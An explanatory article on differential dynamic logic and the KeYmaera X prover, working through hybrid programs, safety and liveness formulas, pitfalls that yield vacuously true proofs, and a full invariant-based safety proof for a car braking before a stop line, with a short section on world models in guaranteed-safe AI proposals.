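# Differential dynamic logic and interactive theorem proving for cyber-physical models

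## What is a cyber-physical model, and what does proving it safe mean?

A cyber-physical system is a machine in which software controls a physical process, such as a car with adaptive cruise control, a train, or an insulin pump. Differential dynamic logic (dL) is a formal language for describing such machines and proving statements about their behaviour, for example that a car will always stop in time or that two aircraft will always keep their distance. These statements are hard to prove because the software acts only at particular moments, while the car or aircraft keeps moving in between. The computer scientist André Platzer introduced dL in 2007, and the theorem prover KeYmaera X, a program for building and checking proofs, implements it today.

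### A car that must stop before a line

A car is driving on a straight road towards a red light, with a stop line at position m. The model describes the car only by its position x, velocity v and acceleration a. A *state* is one complete set of values for the variables, for instance x = 0 metres, v = 20 metres per second, a = 0. Even this simple model has infinitely many states, because position and velocity can take any value in a range.

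A *differential equation* gives the rate at which a quantity changes. Two of them, x' = v and v' = a, describe the car's motion, where the prime marks a rate of change over time. The position x changes at a rate equal to the velocity v, and the velocity changes at a rate equal to the acceleration a. If a stays constant, the solution is familiar from school physics: after t seconds the velocity is v + at, and the car has travelled vt + at²/2.

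Now and then the software sets the acceleration a to either A (full acceleration) or −b (full braking). The change takes effect at once, and the car keeps that value until the next decision. *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera* (Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues, 2015) builds up such a car step by step and adds a clock, which the controller resets at every decision. The controller must decide again before the clock passes a limit ε (epsilon). That limit is the length of the *control cycle*, the longest time the car can go without a new decision. Without the clock, the model would allow a car that had started accelerating to do so forever. Platzer (2012), in *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems*, notes that systems without such a bound are rarely safe.

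Together these pieces form a *hybrid system*, a mathematical model that combines discrete steps with continuous change. In the car's model, the controller sets the acceleration, the car moves for at most ε seconds, and the cycle repeats any number of times. The modeller deliberately leaves some things open, such as how long each stretch of motion lasts or which pedal the controller picks when its rules permit both. Logicians call this nondeterminism. Unlike chance, it involves no probabilities, and a statement about all runs of the model has to hold for every possibility.

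A car that can stop before a line may no longer be able to after accelerating for one control cycle. Suppose braking reduces the speed by 5 metres per second every second (b = 5), the engine increases it by 2 (A = 2), and the control cycle lasts half a second. Stopping from speed v takes v²/(2b) metres, so a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 40 metres. If it is 50 metres from the line, it can still stop in time. But if it accelerates for one full cycle, it covers 10.25 metres and reaches 21 metres per second. It now needs 44.1 metres to stop and has only 39.75 left, so it will overshoot the line by more than 4 metres whatever the controller does next.

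The mistake had no visible effect when it was made. Platzer gives another example, in which a car runs into the one in front. By the time the car brakes, it is physically unable to avoid the crash, and the error was an earlier decision to keep accelerating. The car may therefore accelerate only if the remaining road is long enough for the distance it travels during one cycle of acceleration plus the braking distance from its new, higher speed. In the example, this total is 54.35 metres.

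The car is a teaching example, but the same mathematics applies to trains. In Symbolaris' *Differential Dynamic Logic for Hybrid Systems*, the logic's reference page, a train has to stay short of the end of its movement authority, the stretch of track it has permission to use. Its starting condition is the same as a braking car's, v² ≤ 2b(m − z), where z is the train's position. Researchers also still use small car models. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) uses a simpler one, in which the controller sets the velocity directly, and studies a neural network as that controller.

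### Never past the line, and getting there

"The car never passes the line" is a *safety* property, which means that something bad never happens in any run of the system. Here it means that x ≤ m in every state the system can reach, however long it runs and whichever open choices it makes. A parked car satisfies this, so engineers also want *liveness*, the property that the system achieves something. Platzer states a liveness property for the same car: for every point on the road, the line can be placed so that the car can get past that point.

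"Able to" means only that at least one run gets there, and a car whose controller always brakes will not follow that run. A guarantee that the car arrives whatever happens is a stronger property, and computer scientists often mean this when they talk of liveness. The weaker question, whether some run leads from a given start to a given state, is called *reachability*. The car is safe exactly when no state beyond the line is reachable.

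### Why tests do not settle the question

Driving or simulating the car many times does not establish that it is safe, because the tests can miss a fault. Suppose a programmer simplifies the rule for accelerating, so that the car may accelerate whenever braking at once would leave it at least 15 metres short of the line. With the brakes, engine and cycle from above, this rule is safe at speeds up to about 20.9 metres per second. At 25 metres per second the car needs a reserve of 17.85 metres, so a decision to accelerate is unsafe only if the car makes it between 77.5 and 80.35 metres from the line. The car covers more than 12 metres between decisions at that speed, so it often makes no decision within this 2.85-metre stretch. Thousands of tests at town speeds would pass, and so would many of the faster ones.

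More tests make it more likely that someone finds an unsafe case, but they cannot show that none exists, because they cover only finitely many situations and the safety claim covers infinitely many. Fulton, Mitsch and Platzer (2016) ask the practical question on an early slide of *KeYmaera X Tutorial*: "How many test cases are enough?" A single run in which the car crosses the line does prove it unsafe, and it shows the engineer what to fix.

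Tests can also support a statistical claim. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles without a test driver stepping in. Its failure rate is then probably below one in a million miles, as long as conditions stay the same. Conditions could change if, for example, human drivers got used to such vehicles and started driving more aggressively around them.

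### Searching and proving

Two families of methods go beyond testing. The first uses computer search. *Model checking* explores the states of a model exhaustively. If there are finitely many, the program can in principle visit them all and either confirm that the property holds or produce a run that violates it. *Reachability analysis* extends this idea to continuous motion. The program computes a set that contains every state the system can reach, usually within a limited time, and checks whether that set overlaps the forbidden region.

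Such tools are attractive mainly because they run unattended, but they accept a limited range of models. Platzer observed in 2012 that tools for hybrid systems concentrated on restricted kinds of motion, such as constant rates of change or linear equations. No algorithm can decide reachability for hybrid systems in general, so the tools have to approximate, and a counterexample they report may result from the approximation rather than a real fault.

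In *theorem proving*, we derive the property from the equations instead of visiting states, much as a geometry proof covers all triangles without drawing them. A, b and ε can stay symbols, so a single proof covers every car of this kind, with any positive braking power and any cycle length, running for any length of time. But somebody has to find the proof, and the hard step is often finding an *invariant*, a condition that holds at the start and that every round of the control loop preserves. For the car, "braking now would still stop it in time" is such a condition. The controller's designer may well know the invariant already, having built the controller around it. Platzer considers it an advantage of theorem proving that a person can supply this knowledge when the automation fails.

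The families overlap, since provers also do a fair amount of searching. According to the announcement of a tutorial on KeYmaera X (2016), the prover needed no human help to handle a robot that drives straight to a charging station and stops there, but proving properties of a program that plans the robot's trajectories took manual work or more advanced techniques.

### What counts as a proof

A *formal proof* is a finite chain of formulas in which each one is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. The rules depend only on the shape of the formulas, so a computer can check every step with no knowledge of cars. For example, one axiom of dL is that a property holds after "accelerate or brake" exactly when it holds both after accelerating and after braking. Logicians check once that each axiom and rule is *sound*, meaning that it never leads from truth to falsehood. Every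 derivation that uses them is then sound too, however long it is.

A *proof assistant*, or interactive theorem prover, is a program that helps a person build such a proof. Proof assistants tend to be large, and large programs have bugs. The usual remedy is a *kernel*, a small part of the program that is the only part able to accept a theorem as proved. The rest of the program can use guesswork to search for a proof, because an error there can at worst make the proof attempt fail.

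Fulton and colleagues put the trusted core of KeYmaera X at 1,652 lines of code, against 65,989 for its predecessor KeYmaera and about 100,000 for SpaceEx, a reachability tool. These are self-reported estimates for tools that do different jobs, so the exact figures matter little. The KeYmaera X figure also excludes the outside software, Mathematica or Z3, to which it sends questions of real-number arithmetic (Platzer, 2019, *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*). Unless the user has that software's answers checked separately, which works only for problems of moderate size, an error in the software could end up in a theorem.

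Checking a proof takes no ingenuity, even if finding it took a great deal, so it does not matter who or what found it. Dalrymple and colleagues compare a proof to a needle in a haystack, which is hard to find but easy to recognise. A checker can be written in a few hundred lines of code, they write, and people then need to understand those lines rather than the proof.

### The model and the machine

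A proof applies only to the model, however good the proof is. Platzer jokingly points out that renaming the file bouncing-ball.kyx to car.kyx and proving it does not make any actual car safer. The file is not even a good model of a ball, since it assumes that the ball loses no speed when it bounces.

The car example above rests on similar assumptions. If a wet road cuts the braking from 5 to 4, stopping from 20 metres per second takes 50 metres instead of 40. A theorem about a car with b = 5 is still true, but it no longer applies to the car on the road. Leaving b as a symbol helps only if someone gives the controller the right value. *The KeYmaera X Theorem Prover*, a talk summary, concedes that every model deviates from the real world somewhere, and that "all bets are off" if the real system does not fit the model.

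A modeller can also assume too much without noticing. Platzer restricts the car's motion to v ≥ 0, so that it never rolls backwards, and points out that a proof of "the velocity is never negative" is then trivial. This restriction is harmless, because brakes do not push a car into reverse. But a modeller who wrote x ≤ m there instead would get a valid but worthless proof that the car never passes the line. So readers of a safety theorem have to read the model too. The proof also does not show that the real brakes are as strong as b or that the real cycle is as short as ε. Fulton and colleagues count making such assumptions explicit among the benefits of formal models, since engineers would otherwise make them silently.

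### World models in AI safety

Some AI safety researchers want guarantees of this kind for AI systems. Dalrymple and colleagues call their proposal *guaranteed safe AI* and define it by three components. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the world. The *safety specification* is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* provides a certificate, in the most straightforward case a formal proof, that the AI system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. They use "safety" broadly to cover the most important requirements of any kind, not only requirements that something bad never happens. In the car example, the world model would be the equations of motion and the clock, the specification would be "never past the line", the verifier would be KeYmaera X, and the control rule would take the place of the AI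 system.

Building such a thing requires choosing a language for the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues require the language to handle both uncertainty that can be expressed as probabilities and uncertainty where one can at most list the possible outcomes. For human behaviour they suggest nondeterminism, the same device that leaves the car's choices open. The model contains a set of possible human actions, and the verifier has to check the specification for each of them. Differential dynamic logic is one candidate language.

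## How does differential dynamic logic describe a system and its requirements?

A formula of differential dynamic logic combines a small program, which describes the machine, with a claim about the states the program can reach. These *hybrid programs* look much like ordinary code, except that a differential equation can be a statement and several kinds of statement are nondeterministic.

### Hybrid programs

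In the table, x is a variable, e is a polynomial such as v + 2t, Q is a condition on real numbers, and α and β are programs.

| Statement | What it does to the current state |
|---|---|
| `x := e` | x takes the value of e at once, and nothing else changes |
| `x := *` | x takes any real value |
| `?Q` | nothing changes if Q is true; if Q is false, the run ends and does not count |
| `x' = f(x) & Q` | x follows the differential equation for any length of time, possibly zero, while Q stays true |
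| `α ∪ β` | either α runs or β runs |
| `α; β` | α runs, then β runs from the state in which α ended |
| `α*` | α runs any number of times, possibly zero |

The meaning of a program is a set of pairs of states, each consisting of a start state and a possible end state. For instance, the pair (ω, ν) belongs to `α; β` if α has a run from ω to some state μ and β has a run from μ to ν. The test `?Q` pairs each state in which Q is true with itself. From any other state it has, in the words of *Chemical Case Studies in KeYmaera X* (2022), no final states. A failed test therefore removes the run from the model rather than producing an error for the prover to examine. The condition Q after the & sign, called the *evolution domain*, works similarly. The motion has to stop before Q becomes false, and if Q is false at the start, the equation has no run.

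Other constructs are abbreviations. "If Q then α else β" is `(?Q; α) ∪ (?¬Q; β)`. Either branch may be chosen, but only one test can succeed. Platzer even defines `x := *` as an abbreviation for `x' = 1 ∪ x' = −1`, which lets x rise or fall for any length of time. Following an arbitrary assignment with a test restricts the variable to a range. For example, `a := *; ?(−b ≤ a ∧ a ≤ A)` allows any acceleration between full braking and full throttle, and a proof about it covers every controller that stays within those limits.

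### Formulas about all runs and about some run

The grammar of formulas is short:

```
P, Q ::= e = d | e ≥ d | ¬P | P ∧ Q | ∀x P | [α]P
```

The simplest formulas compare two polynomials. Other formulas are built by negating a formula, joining two formulas with "and", quantifying over all real values of a variable, or putting a program α in a box in front of a formula P, written [α]P. "Or", "implies" (→) and "there is" (∃) are abbreviations, as is the diamond formula ⟨α⟩P, which stands for ¬[α]¬P.

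The box formula [α]P is true in a state ω if P is true in every state that α can reach from ω. The diamond formula ⟨α⟩P is true in ω if P is true in at least one such state. KeYmaera X proves that a formula is *valid*, which means that it is true in every state.

By this definition, [α]P is true whenever α has no runs, whatever P is, so `[?(0 = 1)] x = 7` is a valid formula. The definition refers only to the states in which runs end, but a differential equation may stop at any moment, so every state along the way is the end of some shorter run. A car that crosses the line and comes back therefore still violates the requirement.

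### Where the notation came from

A typical safety claim has the form A → [α]B, which means that if A is true at the start, B is true after every run of α. Tony Hoare's 1969 logic had statements of this kind for ordinary programs. In 1976 Vaughan Pratt introduced *dynamic logic*, in which a program in a box is an operator like "not" that can stand in front of any formula. Boxes can appear inside other boxes or next to diamonds, which Hoare's notation does not allow. In papers from 2007 and 2008, Platzer extended dynamic logic to hybrid systems by letting variables range over the real numbers and treating differential equations as programs.

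Researchers already had a notation for hybrid systems, the *hybrid automaton*. This is a graph whose nodes are modes, such as "accelerating" and "braking", each with its own differential equation and evolution domain. The edges are jumps between modes, each with a condition for taking it and new values for some variables. Every hybrid automaton can be translated into a hybrid program, though the result can be clumsy. Platzer's mechanical translation of a two-mode car has an extra variable for the current mode and a choice between five alternatives, while a program written by hand needs a choice between two. He built the logic on programs because each part of a program is itself a program with its own meaning, so a proof can deal with the model one part at a time.

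### The car in full

The car from the previous section, which must not pass a line at m, looks like this:

```
car ≡ ( ((?S; a := A) ∪ a := −b);
        t := 0;
        {x' = v, v' = a, t' = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ε} )*

S   ≡ 2b(m − x) ≥ v² + (A + b)(Aε² + 2εv)
```

The first line is the controller's choice of pedal, the second resets the clock, and the third describes the motion. The star repeats all three any number of times. Braking has no test in front of it, so the controller can always brake. S is the earlier rule for accelerating, with both sides multiplied by 2b. With the same numbers as before, it again requires 54.35 metres.

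The safety formula is:

```
A ≥ 0 ∧ b > 0 ∧ v² ≤ 2b(m − x)  →  [car] x ≤ m
```

If the car is initially able to stop before the line, it never passes the line. The formula is valid, and its proof is in the next section.

A, b, ε and m are variables in this formula, like x and v, so the formula is valid only if it is true for all their values. A simulation, by contrast, covers one car on one journey. An engineer can substitute numbers afterwards without a new proof. If a wet road cuts b to 4, for example, the distance required by S rises from 54.35 metres to about 65.4. The symbols also show how each parameter affects the required distance. With the original brakes, halving the control cycle to a quarter of a second reduces the distance from 54.35 metres to about 47.1. Because S contains the product of ε and v, a shorter cycle reduces the distance more for a faster car.

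### Requirements beyond plain safety

Boxes can relate a condition on the present to a claim about the future:

```
v ≥ 0 ∧ b > 0  →  ( v² ≤ 2b(m − x)  ↔  [x' = v, v' = −b] x ≤ m )
```

The left side of the double arrow is arithmetic on the current values, and the right side is the claim that the car stays behind the line for as long as it brakes. Because the two are equivalent, the starting condition of the safety theorem is necessary as well as sufficient. From any other state, the car would cross the line even if it braked immediately.

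Nesting one box in another gives a way to design the test S:

```
[t := 0; {x' = v, v' = A, t' = 1 & v ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ε}] [x' = v, v' = −b] x ≤ m
```

The car is still not past the line after any acceleration of up to ε seconds followed by any amount of braking. S expresses the same condition in plain arithmetic, which a controller can evaluate from its current readings. Platzer describes a richer version of dL that accepts such nested formulas directly as tests, but these tests are harder to implement because they refer to future states.

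Reaching a goal takes a diamond. The earlier liveness property, that a suitable position of the line lets the car get past any given point, becomes:

```
v ≥ 0 ∧ A > 0 ∧ b > 0 ∧ ε > 0  →  ∀p ∃m ⟨car⟩ x ≥ p
```

The claim would be false if ∃m came before ∀p, because no single line lets the car get past every point.

Mixed formulas go further. [α]⟨β⟩P means that β can still reach P whatever α has done, which suits a recovery manoeuvre. Engineers also want a controlled system to be *stable*, so that a small disturbance has only a small effect. Platzer (2024), in *Hybrid Dynamical Systems Logic and Its Refinements*, writes this as a formula too. For a single variable that should stay near zero, it amounts to:

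```
∀r>0 ∃s>0 ∀x ( x² < s²  →  [x' = f(x)] x² < r² )
```

However small the distance r, there is a distance s such that a system starting within s of zero always stays within r.

dL can put two systems side by side in one formula, for instance to state that the car is safe wherever immediate braking would be. An extension, differential refinement logic, compares them directly. Its formula α ≤ β is true in a state if β can reach every state that α can reach from there. Platzer uses it to compare two designs of the car. In an *event-triggered* model, the evolution domain interrupts the motion just before the car misses its last chance to brake. This is easy to verify, because the controller need not look ahead, but hard to build, because a sensor would have to watch continuously. The model with the clock is *time-triggered* and much closer to real hardware. One can prove the event-triggered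 car safe and then prove that the time-triggered car never reaches a state the other could not. Its safety follows.

### When two players make the choices

In dL, [α]P means that P is true however the choices in the program α are made, and ⟨α⟩P means that P is true for at least one way of making them. In a real system, the controller makes some choices and the surroundings make others, so *differential game logic* (dGL) divides the choices between two players, Angel and Demon. Angel makes them all by default, and the operator `^d` swaps the roles in the part of the program it encloses. In dGL, [α]P means that Demon has a *winning strategy*, a way of playing that ends in a state where P is true however Angel plays. ⟨α⟩P means that Angel has a way of reaching such a state however Demon plays. If Demon has no choices, both formulas mean the same as in dL.

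Platzer gives a small example:

```
b > 0 ∧ v² ≤ 2b(m − x)  →  [(a := A ∪ a := −b)^d; {x' = v, v' = a}] x ≤ m
```

In this formula, Demon picks a pedal, and Angel then decides how long the car drives. The formula means that if the brakes work and the car can still stop before the line, Demon can keep it from passing the line, whatever Angel does. Demon wins by braking, because the car then stays at or before m however long it drives. Without the `^d`, Angel would pick both the pedal and the driving time, and the formula would need extra assumptions that make A a brake too.

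If the `^d` encloses the differential equation instead, Demon decides how long the car drives. The theorem is then true but useless, because Demon can pick zero seconds and win from any state with x ≤ m.

Games are useful for modelling agents that unintentionally interfere with each other, such as Platzer's example of two pilots who both try to avoid a collision by climbing above the other aircraft. In dL, every box formula about a program with no runs is true, but in a game, Demon loses if Angel can force him into a position where he has no permitted move, even if his goal is as trivial as x² ≥ 0. Neither logic assigns probabilities to the choices, which requires a separate extension.

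### True theorems about useless models

Because failed tests delete runs, a theorem can be true only because the model has lost every run in which something could go wrong. Suppose a modeller swaps x and m in the test S and writes 2b(x − m) on the left. If A and ε are positive, no car that is still before the line can pass this test, because the left side is negative and the right side is positive. The safety formula remains valid, but it now describes a car that only brakes. The modeller can detect the mistake by trying, and failing, to prove that the diamond formula `⟨?S; a := A⟩ true` holds in at least one permitted starting state with v ≥ 0. The liveness formula above would not help, because its ∃m could place the line behind the car, where the swapped test succeeds.

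Contradictory assumptions are worse, because if no state satisfies the starting conditions, the implication is valid for any program and any claim. A separate proof that such a state exists rules this out. For contradictions among the tests inside the program, Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues (2022), in *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic*, mention proving that one pass through the loop has at least one run that meets the requirement. The diamond modality has to contain the loop's body rather than the whole loop, because a loop can always run zero times and skip the tests.

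*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026), which deals with computer-checked mathematics in general, applies another check to finished proofs by replacing the theorem's goal with a meaningless placeholder and running the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, the assumptions probably contradict each other. A statement about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals prompted this check. Its formal version had passed a comparison with the original text, even though two of its assumptions could not both be true.

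The worthless proof mentioned earlier, in which a modeller restricts the motion to x ≤ m, relies on an evolution domain that stops time before the accident. Event-triggered models are prone to the same mistake. If the domain includes v ≤ 22 so that the controller can react before the car gets any faster, one can prove that the speed never exceeds 22 even for a controller that always accelerates, because the model stops time at 22 metres per second. Substituting such a controller and repeating the proof reveals the problem. Adding a second copy of the motion with the domain v ≥ 22 repairs the model, because the car can then exceed 22 unless the controller prevents it.

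Selvaraj and colleagues found subtler versions in a model of an automated car that must stop for stationary obstacles. In every cycle the model picks an obstacle position, subject to a test that the car can still brake in time. The test seems reasonable because no controller can avoid an obstacle that appears right in front of the bumper. Their faulty controller checks only that the car will not hit the obstacle within the next cycle, and ignores the distance needed to brake afterwards. KeYmaera X nevertheless proved the model safe. For example, suppose the car stands 1 metre from the obstacle and accelerates at 1.8 m/s² for one second. It is then 0.1 metres away and needs 0.54 metres to stop. But in the next cycle the obstacle's old position fails the test, so the only remaining runs are those in which the obstacle has moved out of the way.

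To fix this, they require a further proof that, from every state satisfying the loop invariant, the obstacle can stay where it is or appear anywhere beyond. The faulty controller does not meet this requirement. In another variant, the assumptions about the car's route-following software were so strict that the safety controller never had anything to do. The diamond check does not catch this, because the model has plenty of good runs. Deleting the controller reveals the problem, because if the invariant still holds, the proof never depended on the controller. A corrected model, whose acceleration test is S with the variables renamed, met both conditions.

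Dotzel, Mitsch and Platzer (2023), in *A Usage-Aware Sequent Calculus for Differential Dynamic Logic*, label every assumption, test and domain condition and track which of them the proof uses. Their method lists the conditions that the modeller could drop or loosen, and they prove that these changes keep the formula valid. This avoids deleting parts one at a time and proving everything again, which is slow because real arithmetic takes a lot of computation and there are many combinations to try. In a model of a parachute jump, the jumper may keep falling with a closed parachute only above 100 metres, and the theorem limits the landing speed. The proof never uses the 100-metre condition, so the guarantee also covers jumpers who open their parachutes lower down.

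## How is a control program proved safe, step by step?

A proof in dL replaces a formula about a program, one piece at a time, with simpler formulas. It ends when the remaining formulas contain no programs, only statements about real numbers, which an algorithm can decide. The car's safety formula is short enough to work through in full.

### Taking a program apart

dL has an axiom for each way of building a program. These are the axioms for programs without motion, where P(e) stands for P with e in place of x:

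```
[x := e] P(x)  ↔  P(e)
[?Q] P         ↔  (Q → P)
[α ∪ β] P      ↔  [α]P ∧ [β]P
[α; β] P       ↔  [α][β]P
[α*] P         ↔  P ∧ [α][α*]P
```

Substitution removes an assignment, so `[v := v + 2] v ≤ 20` becomes `v + 2 ≤ 20`. After a test, the proof may assume the tested condition, because the claim covers only runs that pass the test. A claim about a choice splits into one claim for each option. A claim about α followed by β becomes a box inside a box, `[α][β] P`, which means that after every run of α, every run of β ends with P true.

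All five axioms are equivalences, so the prover can replace the left side with the right anywhere in a larger formula. In every axiom except the one for loops, the programs on the right are smaller than the program on the left, so repeated replacement eventually removes the programs from the formula. This makes the method *compositional*: a claim about a program reduces to claims about its parts. Platzer contrasts this with Hoare's logic, where a proof about α; β requires someone to guess or compute a condition that holds between α and β. In dL, the formula [β]P serves as that condition.

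The axiom for loops unfolds only one round. It requires P to be true now and the same claim about the loop to be true again after one run of α. Unfolding N times covers all runs of up to N rounds, which helps find mistakes. Platzer identifies this with *bounded model checking*, a search that keeps raising N until it finds a bug. But the car may go through any number of control cycles, so unfolding can never complete its safety proof.

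### Replacing motion by its solution

If a differential equation has a solution that we can write down, another axiom replaces the equation with an assignment:

```
[x' = f(x)] P(x)  ↔  ∀r≥0 [x := y(r)] P(x)
```

Here y(r) is the value of x after r seconds of motion. The motion may stop at any moment, so P has to be true after every duration r. For the car, the solution is the earlier one from school physics, with position x + vr + ar²/2 and velocity v + ar. The starting values x and v stay symbols, so one calculation covers every state in which the car could start. If there is an evolution domain, P only has to be true after durations r for which the domain holds at every moment from 0 to r. Equations whose solutions cannot be expressed in real arithmetic need methods other than this axiom.

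Platzer tries the axiom on the simplest claim about braking, that a car which is before the line and brakes will stay before it:

```
v ≥ 0 ∧ x ≤ m  →  [a := −b; {x' = v, v' = a}] x ≤ m
```

The box formula on the right reduces in three steps, and each line below is equivalent to the one above it:

```
[a := −b; {x' = v, v' = a}] x ≤ m
[a := −b] [{x' = v, v' = a}] x ≤ m               (sequence)
[a := −b] ∀r≥0 [x := x + vr + ar²/2] x ≤ m       (solution)
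∀r≥0  x + vr − br²/2 ≤ m                         (assignment, twice)
```

The last line contains no program, so *quantifier elimination*, the procedure that decides real arithmetic, can turn it into an equivalent formula without the "for all r". We can also find this formula by hand. The expression x + vr − br²/2 is a parabola in r that reaches its highest point at r = v/b, when the car has travelled v²/(2b), so the last line is true exactly when v² ≤ 2b(m − x).

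The proof now gets stuck because v ≥ 0 and x ≤ m do not imply v² ≤ 2b(m − x). For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second one metre before the line satisfies both conditions but cannot stop in time. The missing assumption is the formula v² ≤ 2b(m − x) itself. If we add it to the starting conditions, the same steps prove the claim.

This derivation is abbreviated. Platzer's step for the sequence alone takes five lines of formal proof when written out in full, and a computer keeps track of these details.

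### The rule for loops

Proofs use *sequents* to keep track of assumptions. The sequent Γ ⊢ P means that P follows from the assumptions in the list Γ. The loop rule says that to prove the sequent below the line, it is enough to prove the three above it:

```
Γ ⊢ J      J ⊢ [α]J      J ⊢ P
------------------------------
          Γ ⊢ [α*]P
```

The loop invariant J must be true at the start, remain true after each round of the loop, and imply the property P that we want to prove. By induction, J is then true after any number of rounds, and so is P.

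The starting assumptions Γ are missing from the second and third sequents because the loop may already have run many times and changed the variables. A car that started at 20 metres per second may now be going at 30. Facts about b, A and ε remain available, since no statement in the program changes these variables. Platzer includes an axiom that a formula stays true while a program runs if the program changes none of its variables. The proof below therefore uses A ≥ 0 and b > 0 throughout.

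The safety property itself, x ≤ m, is too weak to serve as J. It is true at the start and implies itself, but the loop does not preserve it. If the car is one metre from the line and moving at 20 metres per second, half a second of full braking still carries it 9.375 metres, well past the line. The controller would never let the car reach that state from a permitted start, but x ≤ m does not rule it out. An invariant has to constrain the current state enough to exclude such cases.

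Platzer (2013) teaches the same lesson in *Lecture Notes on Events & Delays* with a ball that a paddle must keep between heights 0 and 5. The safety condition 0 ≤ h ≤ 5 fails as an invariant because a ball at height 5 could still be moving upwards. Adding "if h = 5, then v ≤ 0", where v is the ball's velocity, fixes this. Requiring v ≤ 0 at every height would be too strong, because the ball has to rise after it bounces off the ground.

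Loops inside a diamond need a different argument because the claim is that some run reaches a goal. Platzer's rule for these loops requires a measure of the remaining distance that some run of the loop body can always reduce by a fixed amount. The amount must be fixed because a car that covers half the remaining distance in each round keeps getting closer but never arrives.

### Proving the car safe

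The invariant that works is the condition that braking now would still stop the car in time. The braking calculation has already turned it into arithmetic:

```
J  ≡  v ≥ 0 ∧ v² ≤ 2b(m − x)
```

**J is true at the start.** The safety formula already assumes v² ≤ 2b(m − x), but we have to add the assumption v ≥ 0. This excludes only cars with negative velocity, which have no run that gets past the motion statement because the evolution domain requires v ≥ 0. Platzer's proof leaves v ≥ 0 out of the invariant and takes it from the evolution domain when needed.

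**J implies x ≤ m.** A square is never negative, so v² ≤ 2b(m − x) gives 0 ≤ 2b(m − x). Since b is positive, m − x cannot be negative.

**One round preserves J.** Here we have to take the loop body apart. Write `motion` for the differential equation with its evolution domain. The sequence and choice axioms produce one sequent for each pedal, and the test axiom moves S to the assumptions:

```
braking:        J     ⊢  [a := −b][t := 0][motion] J
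accelerating:   J, S  ⊢  [a := A][t := 0][motion] J
```

The solution axiom now replaces the differential equation with its solution. The clock starts at 0 and runs at rate 1, so after r seconds it reads r, and the domain condition t ≤ ε becomes r ≤ ε. Solving the equation has to come before substituting 0 for t, because substituting first would turn t' = 1 into the meaningless 0' = 1. The domain condition v ≥ 0 becomes v + ar ≥ 0. Checking this condition at the beginning and end of the motion is enough, because a velocity that changes at a constant rate cannot drop below zero in between.

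When the car brakes, its velocity after r seconds is v − br and its position is x + vr − br²/2. The domain already guarantees v − br ≥ 0, so what remains of J is:

```
(v − br)²           ≤  2b(m − x − vr + br²/2)
v² − 2bvr + b²r²    ≤  2b(m − x) − 2bvr + b²r²
v²                  ≤  2b(m − x)
```

The second line multiplies out both sides, and the third cancels the terms they share. The result is part of the invariant J, which we assumed, so braking always preserves J. This calculation did not use r ≤ ε, so braking stays safe for any length of time, and the model can allow it without a test.

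When the car accelerates, the velocity becomes v + Ar and the position x + vr + Ar²/2. The velocity cannot become negative, because A and v are not. For the other half of J, the proof needs:

```
(v + Ar)²                       ≤  2b(m − x − vr − Ar²/2)
v² + 2Avr + A²r² + 2bvr + bAr²  ≤  2b(m − x)
v² + (A + b)(Ar² + 2rv)         ≤  2b(m − x)
```

The second line moves the terms with r to the left, and the third collects them. The inequality has to hold for every r between 0 and ε. As A, b and v are not negative, the left side grows with r, so the longest duration is the hardest case. Setting r = ε gives:

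```
v² + (A + b)(Aε² + 2εv)  ≤  2b(m − x)
```

This is S, the test in the program. The accelerating branch has S among its assumptions, so it also preserves the invariant. This completes the proof that the car never passes the line, for any permitted parameter values and any number of control cycles.

With the earlier numbers (A = 2, b = 5, ε = 0.5 and v = 20), the left side is 400 + 7 × (0.5 + 20) = 543.5. Dividing by 2b = 10 gives the 54.35 metres found before, compared with 40 metres for braking alone.

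S is also the loosest test that works with this invariant, because if S is false, a full cycle of acceleration leads out of J. An engineer may still prefer a simpler, stricter test and could assume, for example, that the car drives at its final speed v + Aε for the whole cycle. In the example, this test requires 0.5 × 21 + 44.1 = 54.6 metres. The proof still works because the stricter test implies S.

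The invariant and the test both require the remaining road to be at least a safe distance, calculated for a duration of zero in the invariant and for a full cycle of length ε in the test. *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) uses this pattern for an automated-driving controller proved in KeYmaera X. It defines the minimal safe distance as one function of duration and applies it in both conditions.

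### What happens with the wrong test

Suppose the controller may accelerate whenever v² ≤ 2b(m − x), that is, whenever the car could still stop if it braked now. This test is weaker than S, and it is a natural mistake, because it repeats the condition that makes the car safe at the moment of the decision. Everything about the proof stays the same except the last step for acceleration, which now reads:

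```
J  ⊢  ∀r (0 ≤ r ≤ ε  →  v² + (A + b)(Ar² + 2rv) ≤ 2b(m − x))
```

The assumption gives the inequality only for r = 0. The same car at 20 metres per second, 40 metres from the line, is a counterexample. It passes the weak test, since 400 ≤ 400. After half a second of acceleration, it has 29.75 metres left and, as before, needs 44.1 to stop. Even if it brakes from then on, it crosses the line about 1.8 seconds later at roughly 12 metres per second.

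A simpler counterexample is a car parked exactly at the line. It passes the weak test because 0 ≤ 0, accelerates for half a second, and ends up 25 centimetres past the line. Unfolding the loop once finds this counterexample, whereas the car that starts at 20 metres per second needs one cycle of acceleration and four of braking before it crosses the line.

The modeller can also derive the repair from the failed sequent. If quantifier elimination removes only r and leaves the other variables as symbols, it produces a condition on the current state under which accelerating is safe. Under the assumptions A ≥ 0, ε ≥ 0 and b > 0, that condition simplifies to S. The modeller therefore does not need to know the right test in advance. Platzer carries an unspecified test through the program steps of his proof and fills it in only when he reaches the arithmetic. In practice, the output may contain cases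 that contradict the assumptions, and somebody has to recognise and discard them.

A proof can fail even when the controller is safe. When x ≤ m failed as an invariant, the counterexample put the car in a state it could never reach, so the proof needed a better invariant. With the weak test, both counterexamples satisfy the starting conditions. The car can start in either state and then cross the line, so no invariant can prove that controller safe.

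### Which steps needed an idea

Most of the proof involved no choice. The structure of the program determined which axiom to apply next, the solution for constant acceleration is routine, and quantifier elimination can decide the remaining inequalities. Noticing that r = ε is the hardest case saved some work, but quantifier elimination works without this simplification. The computation it requires grows steeply with the number of variables, so such simplifications can matter in larger proofs.

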